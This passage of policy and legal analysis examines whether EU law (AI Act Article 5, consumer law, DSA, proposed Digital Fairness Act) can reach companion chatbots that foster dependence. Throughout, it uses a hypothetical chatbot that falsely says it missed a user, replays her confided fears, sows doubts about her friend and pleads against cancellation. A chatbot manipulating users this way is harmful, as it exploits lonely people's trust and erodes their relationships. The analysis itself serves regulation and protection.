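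Studies lasting a year suggest that chatbot use and loneliness influence each other. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. Greater social use of chatbots predicted later loneliness, measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but there was no clear evidence that chatbot use reduced connection. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained companionship with Character.AI predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower well-being. Only 439 of its 1,182 participants completed the second survey about a year later. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but the correction depends on assumptions about why people dropped out.

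Neither year-long study assigned its participants to a chatbot, so the longest randomized evidence here covers about four weeks of use. The example user renews her subscription later than that, in week eight.

### A small average can hide a large effect

Suppose 1,000 people use a companion chatbot, and researchers measure their loneliness on a scale from 0 to 100. The chatbot has no effect on 950 of them but makes the other 50 lonelier by 20 points each. The average increase across all 1,000 users is one point (50 × 20 ÷ 1,000).

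If people's scores normally have a standard deviation of 20 points, an average effect of 1 point is 0.05 standard deviations. The French researchers designed their trial of thousands of people to detect an effect slightly larger than that. A smaller trial would most likely report no significant effect, even though one user in 20 had become much lonelier.

The same one-point average would appear if every user became one point lonelier, which hardly anyone would notice, or if 200 users became less lonely by 5 points while 50 became lonelier by 40. The spread of scores does little to distinguish these cases. In the first case, the standard deviation would rise only from 20 to about 20.5, provided the affected users started no lonelier than the others.

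A trial is more likely to detect an effect if researchers can guess in advance who is at risk. If they could identify a group of 100 users that included all 50 of those affected, the average effect in that group would be 10 points, which a fairly small trial could detect. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) suggests one such group, since people with few social ties who seek emotional support from companions report lower well-being. The example user would probably belong to this group. The finding is a correlation, but researchers can use it to decide whom to recruit for the next trial.

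### What a regulator could use

An average effect across the population can justify measures that reach everyone, such as warnings, but it is less useful for deciding what a company must change. The French participants used whatever AI tool they liked, so their results do not identify a harmful feature.

A dose-response curve, which shows how an effect changes as exposure gets stronger, is better suited to product rules. Kirk and colleagues produced one for relationship-seeking. Attachment peaked when they applied the steering vector at half strength and fell at full strength, where people seem to have found the model too intense. A ban on only the most effusive chatbots could therefore leave on sale the ones users get most attached to, and a company that toned down an effusive chatbot might increase attachment. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 sat at about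 0.28 on their scale, where attachment was still rising. Their curve covers only the chatbot's manner. None of these trials randomly varied daily chat time, so they offer no similar basis for a time limit.

Proving what happened to one person is much harder. Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of their participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. They estimate one additional case for every 23 people who got a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. Together, those figures imply that about 25 in every 100 people showed this pattern with the relationship-seeking model, and about 21 in 100 with the relationship-avoiding one.

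Suppose one of those 25 people sues. About 21 of them would probably have shown the same pattern with a cold chatbot, and there is no way to tell from the study who the other four are. On these numbers alone, the chance that the chatbot's manner made the difference for this claimant is roughly one in six, assuming that its manner did not also protect some people from the pattern. That is below the more-likely-than-not standard that civil courts commonly apply. For people who also discussed emotional topics, the estimate is one additional case for every 11 people, which raises the chance to about one in three, still below the standard. Even if the claimant proved causation, she would have shown only that the chatbot's manner made her want it more and like it less, which falls short of emotional dependence.

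The example user would need evidence of her own to improve on those odds. Her chat history might show that the doubts about her friend began before the two drifted apart, and the club's records might show that she attended every week until she subscribed. She could also point out that she chatted far longer than ten minutes a day, though no trial shows how much difference that makes.

A regulator would not have to identify the four people in each hundred to decide whether to order a design change. If the trial's estimate held for an app with a million users, that group would include about 40,000 people.

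## The EU AI Act's ban on manipulative AI

Regulators in the European Union can already use the AI Act to force a manipulative chatbot off the market before it has harmed anyone. The Act, a 2024 law, sets stricter rules for AI systems that pose greater risks, and Article 5 bans some practices outright. The bans in Article 5(1)(a) and (b) concern manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people, and have applied since 2 February 2025. They cover every kind of AI system, including general-purpose assistants and companion chatbots.

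Two other texts help to interpret the bans. *Recital 29*, a paragraph in the EU AI Act's preamble, explains their purpose. The European Commission's February 2025 *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* go through the conditions one at a time with examples. The guidelines are not binding, according to the Commission's notice announcing them, *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the bans authoritatively.

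| Element | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Effect on behaviour | Has the objective or effect of materially distorting it | The same |
| Effect on reasoning | Appreciably impairs the ability to make an informed decision | None required |
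| Decision | One the person would not otherwise have taken | None required |
| Harm | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | The same |

A regulator has to establish every element in a column, and a plausible causal link between them.

### Which techniques count

Subliminal techniques, such as images flashed too quickly to notice, work outside conscious awareness. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information. The Act does not define "purposefully manipulative" techniques, which are the most relevant to companion chatbots. The European Commission describes them as techniques that are designed to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy, or that objectively aim to do so. One of its examples is a system that tailors persuasive messages to a person's data or vulnerabilities.

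The example user could read every message she received, so a regulator would struggle to call any of them subliminal. The chatbot's claim to have missed her was false, but it may not have deceived her, because she knew she was talking to software. The reminders of her fears are easier to classify as manipulative, because the chatbot built them from what she had confided. They could still count as manipulative if she was aware of their influence, since the Commission, following Recital 29, includes techniques that people notice but cannot resist.

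The European Commission says the ban can apply to a system that learned manipulative techniques from its training data, or from reinforcement learning from human feedback, whatever the company intended. Companion chatbots plausibly learn to flatter and reassure users in this way. But the word "purposefully" in the ban seems to require that somebody meant to manipulate the user, so a court might reject the Commission's broad reading. The Commission itself says that authorities should interpret Article 5, which contains the ban, narrowly because breaches carry the Act's highest fines.

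The guidelines also offer companies a defence that is not in Article 5(1)(a). If manipulation is "merely incidental" and the company has taken appropriate measures against likely significant harm, the Commission would not treat the technique as purposefully manipulative. The company in the example could say that the doubts about the user's friend were an incidental by-product of training. That would be harder to believe if the company's records showed the same pattern with many other users, or if it had never checked.

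### Distorting behaviour without meaning to

The Commission's original proposal covered only systems intended to distort behaviour. Lawmakers later extended it to systems that merely have that effect, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data-protection think tank. The change matters for relational influence because a company may want users to feel attached to its chatbot without wanting them to give up their friends.

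A regulator can act before a system has distorted anyone's behaviour, because the European Commission borrows a principle from EU consumer law under which a practice need only be capable of doing so. The evidence can include scientific research and information about how the system affects people in real life. The trial by Kirk and colleagues would be useful evidence, because a regulator only has to show what a design is likely to do to users.

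The regulator would normally consider the effect on an average member of the group the system targets. The Commission accepts that this may work badly when manipulation is highly personalised, as it could be in a product that adapts to each user's fears. In such cases, it would let authorities examine the effect on particular individuals instead.

### A decision she would not otherwise have taken

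Under Article 5(1)(a), the distortion of a person's behaviour must impair her ability to make an informed decision and lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have taken. The European Commission says the bans also protect people outside commercial settings, so the decision need not involve money. Leaving a club can count, as can renewing a subscription.

Growing reliance on a chatbot is harder to describe as a decision. The example user opened the app most evenings until it became a habit, without ever deciding to depend on it. The Commission's explanation of material distortion may help, because it includes causing people "to behave in a way or to take a decision" that they otherwise would not have. But Article 5(1)(a) mentions only a decision, and a court that thought the two conflicted would have to follow the article.

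The Commission says an informed decision requires understanding the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's own behaviour. Few users of companion chatbots can know much about those effects. The user in the example knew what the app cost and what it did, but probably not how its training had shaped its replies.

Her ignorance alone is not enough, because the technique must also substantially reduce her ability to decide. Her decision to renew after eight weeks of conversations she enjoyed looks much like a satisfied customer's choice. Her decision to leave the club is the more promising example, if her chat history shows that the replies steered her away from other people. A regulator would not have to find a single message that did this, because the Commission accepts that techniques can have a compound impact. The regulator could consider the reminders,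 the expressions of affection and the remarks about her friend together.

The company would probably reply that it had only persuaded her. According to the European Commission, lawful persuasion can appeal to emotions, as long as it is open about the system's aims and leaves people free to choose. The Commission also considers consent, and would not call a language-learning system manipulative for using subliminal techniques if it did so openly and users freely agreed.

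The example user agreed to warmth when she subscribed to an artificial friend, but not to having her real friendships undermined. Her case would be stronger if the company had used her chats to time the renewal notice for an evening when she was miserable. The Commission gives a similar example, in which an advertising system secretly infers people's emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. Nothing suggests that her company timed its notice this way.

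### Significant harm, and harm that builds up

The Act clearly takes cumulative harm into account. Recital 29 includes harms that accumulate over time, and the European Commission says psychological harm in particular may build up without being immediately apparent. The Commission lists cumulative effects among the factors that determine whether harm is significant, along with severity, scale, duration, reversibility and the person's vulnerability. It adds that the ban applies regardless of when the harm materialises, provided the harm is reasonably likely, and mentions addiction-like behaviour as an example.

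The guidelines describe one companion app that may cause significant harm and one that is unlikely to. The first uses human-like features and emotional cues that make users emotionally dependent and encourage addiction-like behaviour, which could lead to suicidal behaviour or harm to others. The second has a human-like design that responds to emotions, which makes it more appealing and engaging. The Commission considers the second app outside the ban as long as it does not use other manipulative practices that are likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment.

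The two apps could look almost identical when they go on sale. They differ mostly in how users respond, so a company may not know which kind it has built until it studies its users over time.

The example user is somewhere between the two. She has dropped a regular source of company, but nobody has shown that she would find it hard to stop chatting, so it is unclear whether she is emotionally dependent. She has also lost a year's fee. The Commission says that short-term, reversible effects may be less significant unless they occur frequently, and she could go back to her club next week. A regulator would probably conclude that she had not suffered significant harm. The answer could be different if this went on for two years and left her with no friends to return to.

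Small harms to many people are not enough to trigger the ban either. The number of people affected is relevant, but the Commission says the effects on individuals must always be material and significant. If an app led 40,000 users to go out slightly less often, that alone would probably not meet the standard. Small harms to many people count more readily under the US unfairness test.

The harm must also result from the distorted behaviour. If a chatbot made someone sadder without changing her behaviour, Article 5(1)(a) would not obviously apply. This limitation is easy to overlook because the Commission discusses emotional harm at length.

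The company might blame the harm on the example user's existing loneliness. The Commission excludes harm from outside factors that a company could not reasonably foresee or control, such as depression caused by unknown events in a user's personal life. This argument is weaker for companion chatbots, because people tell them about their personal lives. The example user's chatbot had a record of her fears and kept asking about them.

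### Why loneliness is not a listed vulnerability

Article 5(1)(b) seems better suited to relational influence because it requires that a person's behaviour be distorted, but not that they make a decision. The European Commission explains that the people the provision protects are already less able to make informed decisions, so a regulator need not prove that the system impaired that ability. If a user gave up a weekly club, that would count as a change in behaviour, even if she had drifted away without deciding to leave.

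But the example user's case fails at an earlier step, because she does not belong to a protected group. The Commission says that loneliness is not a "specific social or economic situation", since anyone may experience it. That reasoning is not entirely convincing, because anyone can lose a job too, and the Commission accepts that temporary unemployment may qualify.

The ban could cover a lonely user who also has a listed characteristic, such as age, disability or economic situation. The Commission's definition of disability includes long-term mental impairments, so someone with lasting depression might qualify. Age covers older people as well as children, and the Commission notes that manipulators may exploit older people's isolation. In each case, though, the listed characteristic must be what makes the person susceptible. A 35-year-old who became lonely after losing her job would have to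 show that unemployment, and not loneliness in general, made her easier to exploit.

The result would probably change if the example user were 15. One of the Commission's examples is a human-like system that simulates emotions, fosters unhealthy attachment in children and manipulates how long they spend with it. The Commission warns that this may damage their social development and recommends a precautionary approach where the risk is uncertain. A regulator could therefore act against a design used on a teenager but struggle to do so if the user were a lonely adult.

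Article 5(1)(b) does not cover emergent vulnerabilities, which come from using the product, because they are not on its list. The Commission says a regulator can still consider unlisted vulnerabilities, including loneliness, under Article 5(1)(a), but must then also prove that the person's decision was impaired.

### Does the Act already cover gradual influence?

SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique, a law clinic in Paris, and BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argue in a 2026 report that companion chatbots breach Article 5(1)(a) because their design and functions involve manipulative and deceptive techniques that distort behaviour and cause significant harm. That goes too far if applied to every companion chatbot, because the ban requires harm to be at least reasonably likely, and trials of chatbot use have produced mixed results.

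The same report calls the Act's safeguards "feeble", partly because the harm threshold allows manipulation up to a certain point. That criticism is sound, because someone can manipulate a person without doing her significant harm, and Article 5 leaves such cases to other laws. The report also recommends that lawmakers recognise psychological damage without requiring physical harm. The Commission already does this in principle, as the report acknowledges elsewhere. But the Commission's main example of a harmful companion app ends in suicidal behaviour, so a cautious authority might wait for harm nearly as serious before acting.

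Teo and colleagues are more doubtful that the ban fits. They object to the law's focus on decisions, including in Article 5(1)(a), whose framing they call "transactional-type". They also doubt that a ban that applies from the outset can depend on individual experiences, since these vary. Some users credit chatbots with improving their mental health, while some families blame chatbots for deaths.

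The Commission's guidelines partly answer both objections. Under them, the affected decision can concern a friendship as well as a purchase, and a regulator can judge objectively what harm is likely without waiting for each user's account. But the ban still applies only if a change in the user's feelings leads them to act differently.

Teo and colleagues accept that accumulated harm can count under the Act but complain that nobody has explained how to assess it. The guidelines support their complaint, because the Commission lists factors but does not say how much dependence is too much, how long it must last or how an authority should measure it. The trials used questionnaires to measure emotional dependence, but no one has decided what score would amount to significant harm.

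The wording could therefore cover gradual influence, but proving the required level of harm in court would be harder. A serious case of dependence, supported by a long chat history and medical records, might well succeed. The example user's case probably would not, even if a regulator proved every other element.

*AI Companions* (2026), a policy briefing from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, recommends that the EU treat companion apps as a distinct "high-risk" category under the Act. Companies would then have duties such as assessing an app's impact, reporting incidents and monitoring the app after release, whether or not anyone had proved manipulation. These duties would also apply to harmless apps, but they could produce the long-term evidence that an Article 5 case needs.

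Even if lawmakers agreed to add companion chatbots to the high-risk category, many of the obligations for that category would not apply until 2027 or 2028. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law that amended the Act, postponed them, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The Act's existing rules on emotion recognition are little help in the meantime. Teo and colleagues point out that these rules focus on systems that read people's feelings, for instance from their faces, whereas a companion chatbot's influence comes largely from seeming to have feelings of its own.

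### Telling users that they are talking to AI

Article 50(1) of the Act has a much simpler trigger. If a system interacts directly with people, its provider must design it so that those people know they are dealing with AI. No one has to prove manipulation, vulnerability or harm. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the Associated Press report *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026).

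The duty helps people who would otherwise mistake a chatbot for a human, which matters for scams and apps that resemble dating services. It does not help the example user, who knew from the start that her friend was software. Participants in the trials that followed chatbot users for weeks also knew they were talking to software, and some became attached anyway. Those trials did not compare labelled chatbots with unlabelled ones, so they cannot show whether a label weakens attachment a little.

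Teo and colleagues argue that disclosure relies on users acting rationally on the facts they are given, but their attachment comes from the emotions that the conversation arouses. They add that labelling a chatbot as artificial is of little use if it still behaves like a person. For example, the AI Accountability Lab found that Replika keeps a "diary" of what the character supposedly did and thought while the user was away, so users who have been told that the character is artificial still see new stories about its life.

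Timing is another weakness. The AI Accountability Lab examined five companion apps and found a single static notice, shown during account creation and at the bottom of the chat screen. It argues that users get used to such a notice and stop paying attention, and suggests pop-ups triggered by the time spent or the intensity of the messages. This is plausible, but the lab reviewed the apps' design and did not test whether repeated warnings change anyone's behaviour. They should be tested first, because Frei and Sparzynski point out that knowing they are talking to a program can make some people trust it more.

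Better disclosure would tell users what the relationship might do to them. Teo and colleagues want companies to explain how they train their chatbots and the benefits and dangers of using them. That would address what the example user doesn't know more directly than the words "this is an AI". It might also help the company in court, since a user who had read a clear warning about dependence would find it harder to argue that her decision was uninformed.

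A company cannot escape Article 5 just by labelling its chatbot as AI. The European Commission considers disclosure a mitigating measure because it reduces the risk of deception, but says a chatbot may still distort behaviour despite the notice. If it does, and the other conditions are met, the ban can apply. Complying with Article 50's disclosure rule may make a company look more responsible, but it does not show how the chatbot affected its users over the following months.

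### Penalties and enforcement so far

A company that breaches Article 5 faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National market surveillance authorities enforce the bans. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them, so the example user could start a case without having to prove the breach herself. Even if her complaint succeeded, she would need consumer law or a liability claim to get her money back, because Article 5 does not provide for compensation.

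The Digital Omnibus seems to have left both manipulation bans unchanged. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, and extended the Act's prohibitions to AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual imagery of people without their consent. The new prohibitions took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

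Authorities have been able to enforce Article 5 since 2 August 2025. In early 2026, the opening post of the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* series reported that no authority had announced any action under the article, and that responsibility for enforcement was scattered among many national bodies. As of early December 2026, no Article 5 case against a companion chatbot appears to have become public.

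The known cases against companion apps rest on data-protection law. In July 2026 the AI Accountability Lab knew of only two, both brought by Italy's data protection authority. The case against Character.AI had reached only a preliminary decision. The case against Replika ended in a fine, which SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC put at €5 million, for failings that included poor age checks and having no valid legal basis for using people's data. Such failings are much easier to prove than manipulation, because an authority can find many of them by reading the privacy policy and trying to sign up.

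Enforcement may become more active. The Omnibus expanded the role of the AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator, and McNeil reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The Commission also includes harmful manipulation among the Act's "systemic risks", meaning large-scale dangers from the most capable general-purpose models. The AI Office can therefore question the makers of assistants such as ChatGPT about manipulation without first proving an Article 5 breach. National authorities would still be mainly responsible for a small companion app that runs on someone else's model, and none of the five companies in the AI Accountability Lab's review is based in the EU.

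## EU consumer law: the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and the proposed Digital Fairness Act

The example user has a better chance of getting her yearly fee back under EU consumer law than under the AI Act. The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive does not require proof of significant harm. Since 2022, it has entitled people harmed by an unfair practice to remedies such as compensation, a lower price or an end to the contract. It covers what a business does before, during and after a sale, and binds foreign companies that target consumers in the EU.

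But the Directive protects people only in their dealings as consumers. Most of its rules apply only when a transactional decision is involved, meaning a decision about buying, paying for, keeping or using a product. Renewing a subscription clearly qualifies, but leaving a club is much harder to fit within that definition.

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the Directive with the Digital Fairness Act, which would explicitly address some AI interactions. The Act is still a proposal, so the 2005 Directive still applies.

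### Three ways for a practice to be unfair

| Route | What someone has to show | A possible case in a companion app |
|---|---|---|
| General clause | The company fell short of "professional diligence", the care and good faith people can expect from an honest business in its field, and this is likely to materially distort consumers' economic behaviour | Training a chatbot on users' approval without checking whether they become dependent |
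| Misleading practices | The company gave false or deceptive information, or left out information consumers need, and this is likely to change a transactional decision | Advertising a friend "that really cares" |
| Aggressive practices | The company used harassment, coercion or undue influence that significantly impairs freedom of choice, and this is likely to change a transactional decision | A chatbot that begs a user not to cancel |

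A likely effect on customers' decisions is enough on every route, so a regulator need not prove that any particular customer decided differently. The company's intent does not matter either. In 2015 the Court of Justice of the EU held that a Hungarian cable company could have committed a misleading practice by telling a customer the wrong end date for his contract, even though the error affected only one person and may have been an honest mistake. A company therefore gains little by arguing that it never intended its chatbot to learn to flatter people.

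Undue influence seems to best describe what a companion chatbot might do. The Directive defines it as exploiting a position of power to put pressure on a consumer, even without force, in a way that significantly limits her ability to make an informed decision. The older private law doctrine of the same name works differently. One relevant factor is whether the company knowingly exploited a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair her judgement, and companies that run companion apps know more about their customers' misfortunes than most businesses do.

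The word "pressure" makes it difficult to apply the Directive to a chatbot's gradual influence. In 2019 the Court considered a Polish phone company whose couriers waited while customers signed their contracts. It held that waiting was not aggressive in itself, but that a courier's conduct could be aggressive if it made customers uncomfortable or confused their thinking, for example by warning that they would get worse terms if they delayed. A chatbot that is merely kind to a customer for eight weeks seems closer to the courier who waits quietly.

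The Directive also blacklists some practices as unfair in all circumstances, with no need to show any effect on a decision. One is telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood will be in danger if they don't buy. The drafters had human salespeople in mind, but a chatbot that says it will disappear unless the user renews makes much the same appeal. A court would have to stretch the entry's wording to cover this, because a chatbot is not the trader and has no livelihood.

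### The average consumer

Courts usually judge a practice by its likely effect on an average consumer, whom they assume to be reasonably well informed, observant and cautious. This standard may make it harder to show that a chatbot manipulates people who know it is a program. In 2024, however, the EU Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can affect an average consumer's decisions. The goodbye experiments suggest that chatbots can influence such consumers, since the messages worked on fairly ordinary adults.

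The standard changes for certain groups. Courts consider the average member of an identifiable group if its members are especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, and the company could foresee that the practice was likely to distort only their behaviour. Loneliness is not on the list, but the Commission's 2021 guidance on the Directive, which is not binding, treats vulnerability as something that can depend on a person's situation. It also mentions companies that collect data on people's moods and psychological profiles.

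A regulator might not need the vulnerability rule. When a company directs a practice at a particular group, the Directive's test is the practice's effect on the average member of that group, whether or not the group is vulnerable. If an app advertised itself to lonely people, a regulator could ask how an average lonely adult would respond. The example user would then be close to that average, and nobody would have to decide whether loneliness counts as one of the rule's listed vulnerabilities.

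### How the trigger came to include staying in a chat

The definition of a transactional decision was always fairly broad, since it includes decisions not to act. The Court widened it in 2013, in a case about an Italian supermarket leaflet that advertised a cheap laptop. A customer went to the shop and found none for sale. The Court held that a transactional decision also includes decisions directly related to a purchase, such as the decision to enter the shop.

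The Commission's 2021 guidance applies this idea to online services, and its list of transactional decisions includes continuing to use a service, such as by scrolling through a feed. On that reading, a person can make a transactional decision without spending anything, which matters for the free versions of companion apps.

The goodbye messages fit this reading well. A user who says goodnight and then stays for another minute has continued to use the service, and the Directive requires no minimum level of harm. Someone would still have to show that the message impaired her ability to decide, rather than just giving her a reason to stay.

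Relational influence also becomes easier to describe. A habit that builds over ten weeks cannot be dated to a single day, but each evening the user kept chatting could count as a decision. The Directive's definition of a commercial practice includes a "course of conduct", so a regulator could consider months of messages together.

If continuing to use an app is a transactional decision, then almost any successful feature leads to decisions that people would not otherwise have made, because anything that makes a product enjoyable leads people to use it more. The main question is therefore whether the feature impaired their ability to decide, and the guidance gives regulators much less help with that.

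### The renewal and the club under the Directive

The example user's renewal meets the trigger, and each of the three routes then runs into a different problem.

Under the general clause, a regulator could argue that a careful company would have checked whether its chatbot was turning users against their friends. Proving distortion is harder. Suppose the company had tested the reminders of old fears on half its users, and 60% of that half renewed their subscriptions, compared with 50% of the others. That would be strong evidence that the reminders increase renewals, but it would not show whether they do so by impairing users' judgement or by making the chatbot seem more attentive, which is what subscribers pay for.

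"I missed you" is probably not misleading under the Directive, which allows exaggerated statements that people are not meant to take literally. A claim based on omission is more promising, because the company did not tell her that its training favours replies people like, or that some users become dependent. A court would have to accept that an average consumer needs this information before renewing and might decide differently with it. That seems arguable for the risk of dependence, though the company could cite the mixed results of the trials in its defence.

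An aggressive-practices claim fails on these facts because nobody pressured her to renew. The claim would be much stronger if she had hesitated and the chatbot had responded by playing on her fear of being alone. It would then rest on that one evening's messages, and the eight weeks of messages before them would be evidence of what the company knew.

Her decision to leave the club, by contrast, was not a transactional one, because she had no dealings with the company about it. A regulator could try to reach it indirectly by arguing that the chatbot's design distorted her decision to keep chatting on evenings when she would otherwise have gone out. Leaving the club would then be a consequence of that distorted decision. This argument could support an order to change the design. Compensation for the lost companionship would be much less likely, since she would have to prove that the chats caused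 the loss and that her national law compensates that kind of loss.

The company could also dispute that the chatbot's replies are a commercial practice. The Directive covers conduct directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product, and the company could argue that the replies are the product itself. That argument looks weak to the extent that the replies keep people subscribed, but some academics would rather not leave the question to the courts. A policy brief published by the DSA Observatory (2026), a research project on EU platform law, proposes a wider category of "digital commercial practices" that would include all the influences, designs and interactions consumers meet online. The proposal would also make exploiting "digital vulnerability" an explicit breach of professional diligence.

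### Why the Digital Services Act leaves a gap

The EU already has a rule that looks better suited to manipulation. Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online intermediaries, bars companies from designing or running interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions, whether or not those decisions are transactional.

But Article 25 applies only to online platforms, services that store what users provide and spread it to the public. A private conversation with a chatbot is not spread to the public. Character.AI may be partly covered because users publish characters there for others to talk to, but that would not clearly extend the rule to private chats. Small companies are also exempt.

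Article 25 also excludes practices that the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or EU data-protection law already covers. If the Commission reads "transactional decision" more broadly, more practices fall under the Directive and fewer remain under Article 25. A manipulative message that keeps someone in a chat may therefore fall under the Directive's rule on consumer decisions instead of Article 25's rule on free decisions in general.

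The Digital Services Act requires the very largest platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* notes that one of the Act's recitals states that interface design may stimulate "behavioural addictions". *Digital Fairness Act*, from the Italian news site Punto Informatico, reports that the Commission has used the Act to investigate Meta and TikTok over addictive features. A typical companion app is far too small for the systemic-risk requirement to apply.

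### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The Digital Fairness Act would repeal the Directive but carry over its three routes and its blacklist. Unlike the Directive, it would be a regulation, so it would apply without national laws to implement it. In the explanatory memorandum to the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Commission says the old framework predates the attention economy, and it names risks to people's mental wellbeing as well as to their economic interests.

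Article 3(3) would put the guidance on continued use into binding law. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* as a clarification of how the Directive has come to be interpreted. A company that runs a companion app would lose one defence, namely that an evening's chat involves no transactional decision.

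The Commission also counts wasted time as a loss. In its impact assessment, it estimates that the proposal would prevent €13.7 billion of consumer detriment a year, including the value of time, according to Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*. She advises European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups. This economy-wide estimate doesn't entitle anyone to compensation for lost time, but it suggests that the Commission takes such losses seriously.

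Article 5(3) would rewrite the vulnerability test. The new list, quoted in the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), consists of disability, age, credulity and any specific misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Drafters took the wording on misfortune and circumstance from the existing factors for aggressive practices.

Scholars disagree about whether this helps a lonely adult. Sibony and colleagues see it as recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as fixed categories. Domínguez de Olazábal is more critical, under the heading "Apparently, being vulnerable is no longer enough". She argues that vulnerability online is situational, and that loneliness, exhaustion or money worries can change how someone responds to commercial pressure.

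Both have a point. A circumstance no longer has to resemble infirmity or age, and the quoted words don't require it to have existed before the person encountered the product. Emergent vulnerability could therefore count, which it cannot under the closed list in Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act. But the gravity requirement is demanding. A user who has just lost her husband might meet it, whereas the example user's ordinary loneliness probably would not. In that respect, the new wording might protect the example user less than the 2021 guidance, which has no such requirement.

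The proposal is also narrower than the option the Commission preferred in its impact assessment. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, that option included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities. The proposed article on personalised advertising covers only minors and the use of sensitive categories of data.

### Is a chatbot's reply part of an interface?

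Article 10(1) would forbid traders to design, organise or operate online interfaces in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but it would apply to every trader with an online interface. It would therefore cover companion apps, which fall outside Article 25 because they aren't platforms.

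Much depends on the meaning of "interface", which the Digital Services Act defines as any software, including apps. If the same definition applies here, a companion app is clearly an interface. It is less clear whether a sentence the chatbot generates is part of how the company designs or operates that interface. The word usually refers to buttons, menus and screens, and a company could argue that a reply is content shown on the interface, like an article on a news site.

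A chatbot differs from a news site in that the company chose its persona and trained its manner of speaking. A company that instructs its chatbot to sound hurt when people leave has made a design decision, whether the result appears in a pop-up or in the conversation. A court could accept that and still refuse to treat one odd reply as design, so a regulator would need evidence of a pattern across many users, or the instructions themselves.

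Lawmakers could settle the matter in the wording of the legislation. *Dark Patterns and Addictive Designs*, a paper on the gaps in EU law, recommends defining dark patterns to include algorithmic systems as well as interface designs. That definition would cover a chatbot's replies much more clearly than one limited to interface designs.

The first half of Article 10(1) prohibits manipulating consumers without naming a decision, so it might also reach beyond consumer decisions and apply to the remarks about the example user's friend. But a court would probably want some link to her use of the app, because the word "otherwise" implies that deceiving and manipulating are themselves ways of distorting economic behaviour. The Commission's memorandum supports this reading, stating that the new rules apply "to the extent that such practices qualify as B2C [business-to-consumer] commercial practices".

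### The blacklist

The proposal would add ten deceptive designs to the blacklist. Most of the designs in a leaked draft concern shopping, such as hidden prices and repeated low-stock warnings at checkout. A Chinese financial news report, 东方财富网's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), listed all ten. A companion app might plausibly breach four of the bans.

| Banned design in the draft | How a companion app might breach it |
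|---|---|
| Making it much harder to cancel than to sign up | The user has to argue with the character before she reaches the cancel button |
| Presenting refusal as the wrong choice | The button for declining a renewal reads "No, I'll leave my friend alone" |
| Repeatedly asking users to reverse a decision | The chatbot makes several pleas after a goodbye; one "before you go" is probably not enough |
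| Faking a notification that someone has contacted the user | A phone alert looks like a message from a human friend |

None of the ten entries mentions chatbots or simulated emotion. In its position paper, EDRi (2026) had asked for the blacklist to include "emotionally manipulative framing" designed to pressure people or distort their decisions, which would fit a statement like "I exist solely for you". That entry would have been harder to apply than a ban on confusing double negatives, because someone would have to decide when emotional language becomes manipulative.

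Article 10(3) would let the Commission add to the list later by delegated act, a measure it can adopt under powers granted by lawmakers, without a new law. If research showed that feigned distress stops people from cancelling, the Commission could ban that specific design this way. Sibony and colleagues welcome the power but want it to cover the whole blacklist, including non-digital practices. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts legal argument over how far such a power can go, because the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for legislators.

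### An off switch for a friend

Simulated relationships appear to fall under Article 17, on addictive design. In *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) observe that the Digital Fairness Act and the KIDS Act, a separate proposal to protect minors, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

According to Domínguez de Olazábal, Article 17 recognises that autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, streaks and "certain AI interactions" can encourage compulsive or excessive use. The leaked draft was more specific about AI, according to 东方财富网. It covered systems that simulate interpersonal relationships to encourage people to keep interacting, and it would give users the right to turn this off.

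This trigger differs from the others in EU law because it is a feature of the product. If a company left out a required switch, it would breach Article 17, and under Article 5(4)(c) a breach of the new digital rules is automatically unfair. A regulator would not have to show that the missing switch distorted anyone's decision, but it would still have to show that the article covers the feature. A company could dispute whether its chatbot's warmth encourages compulsive use.

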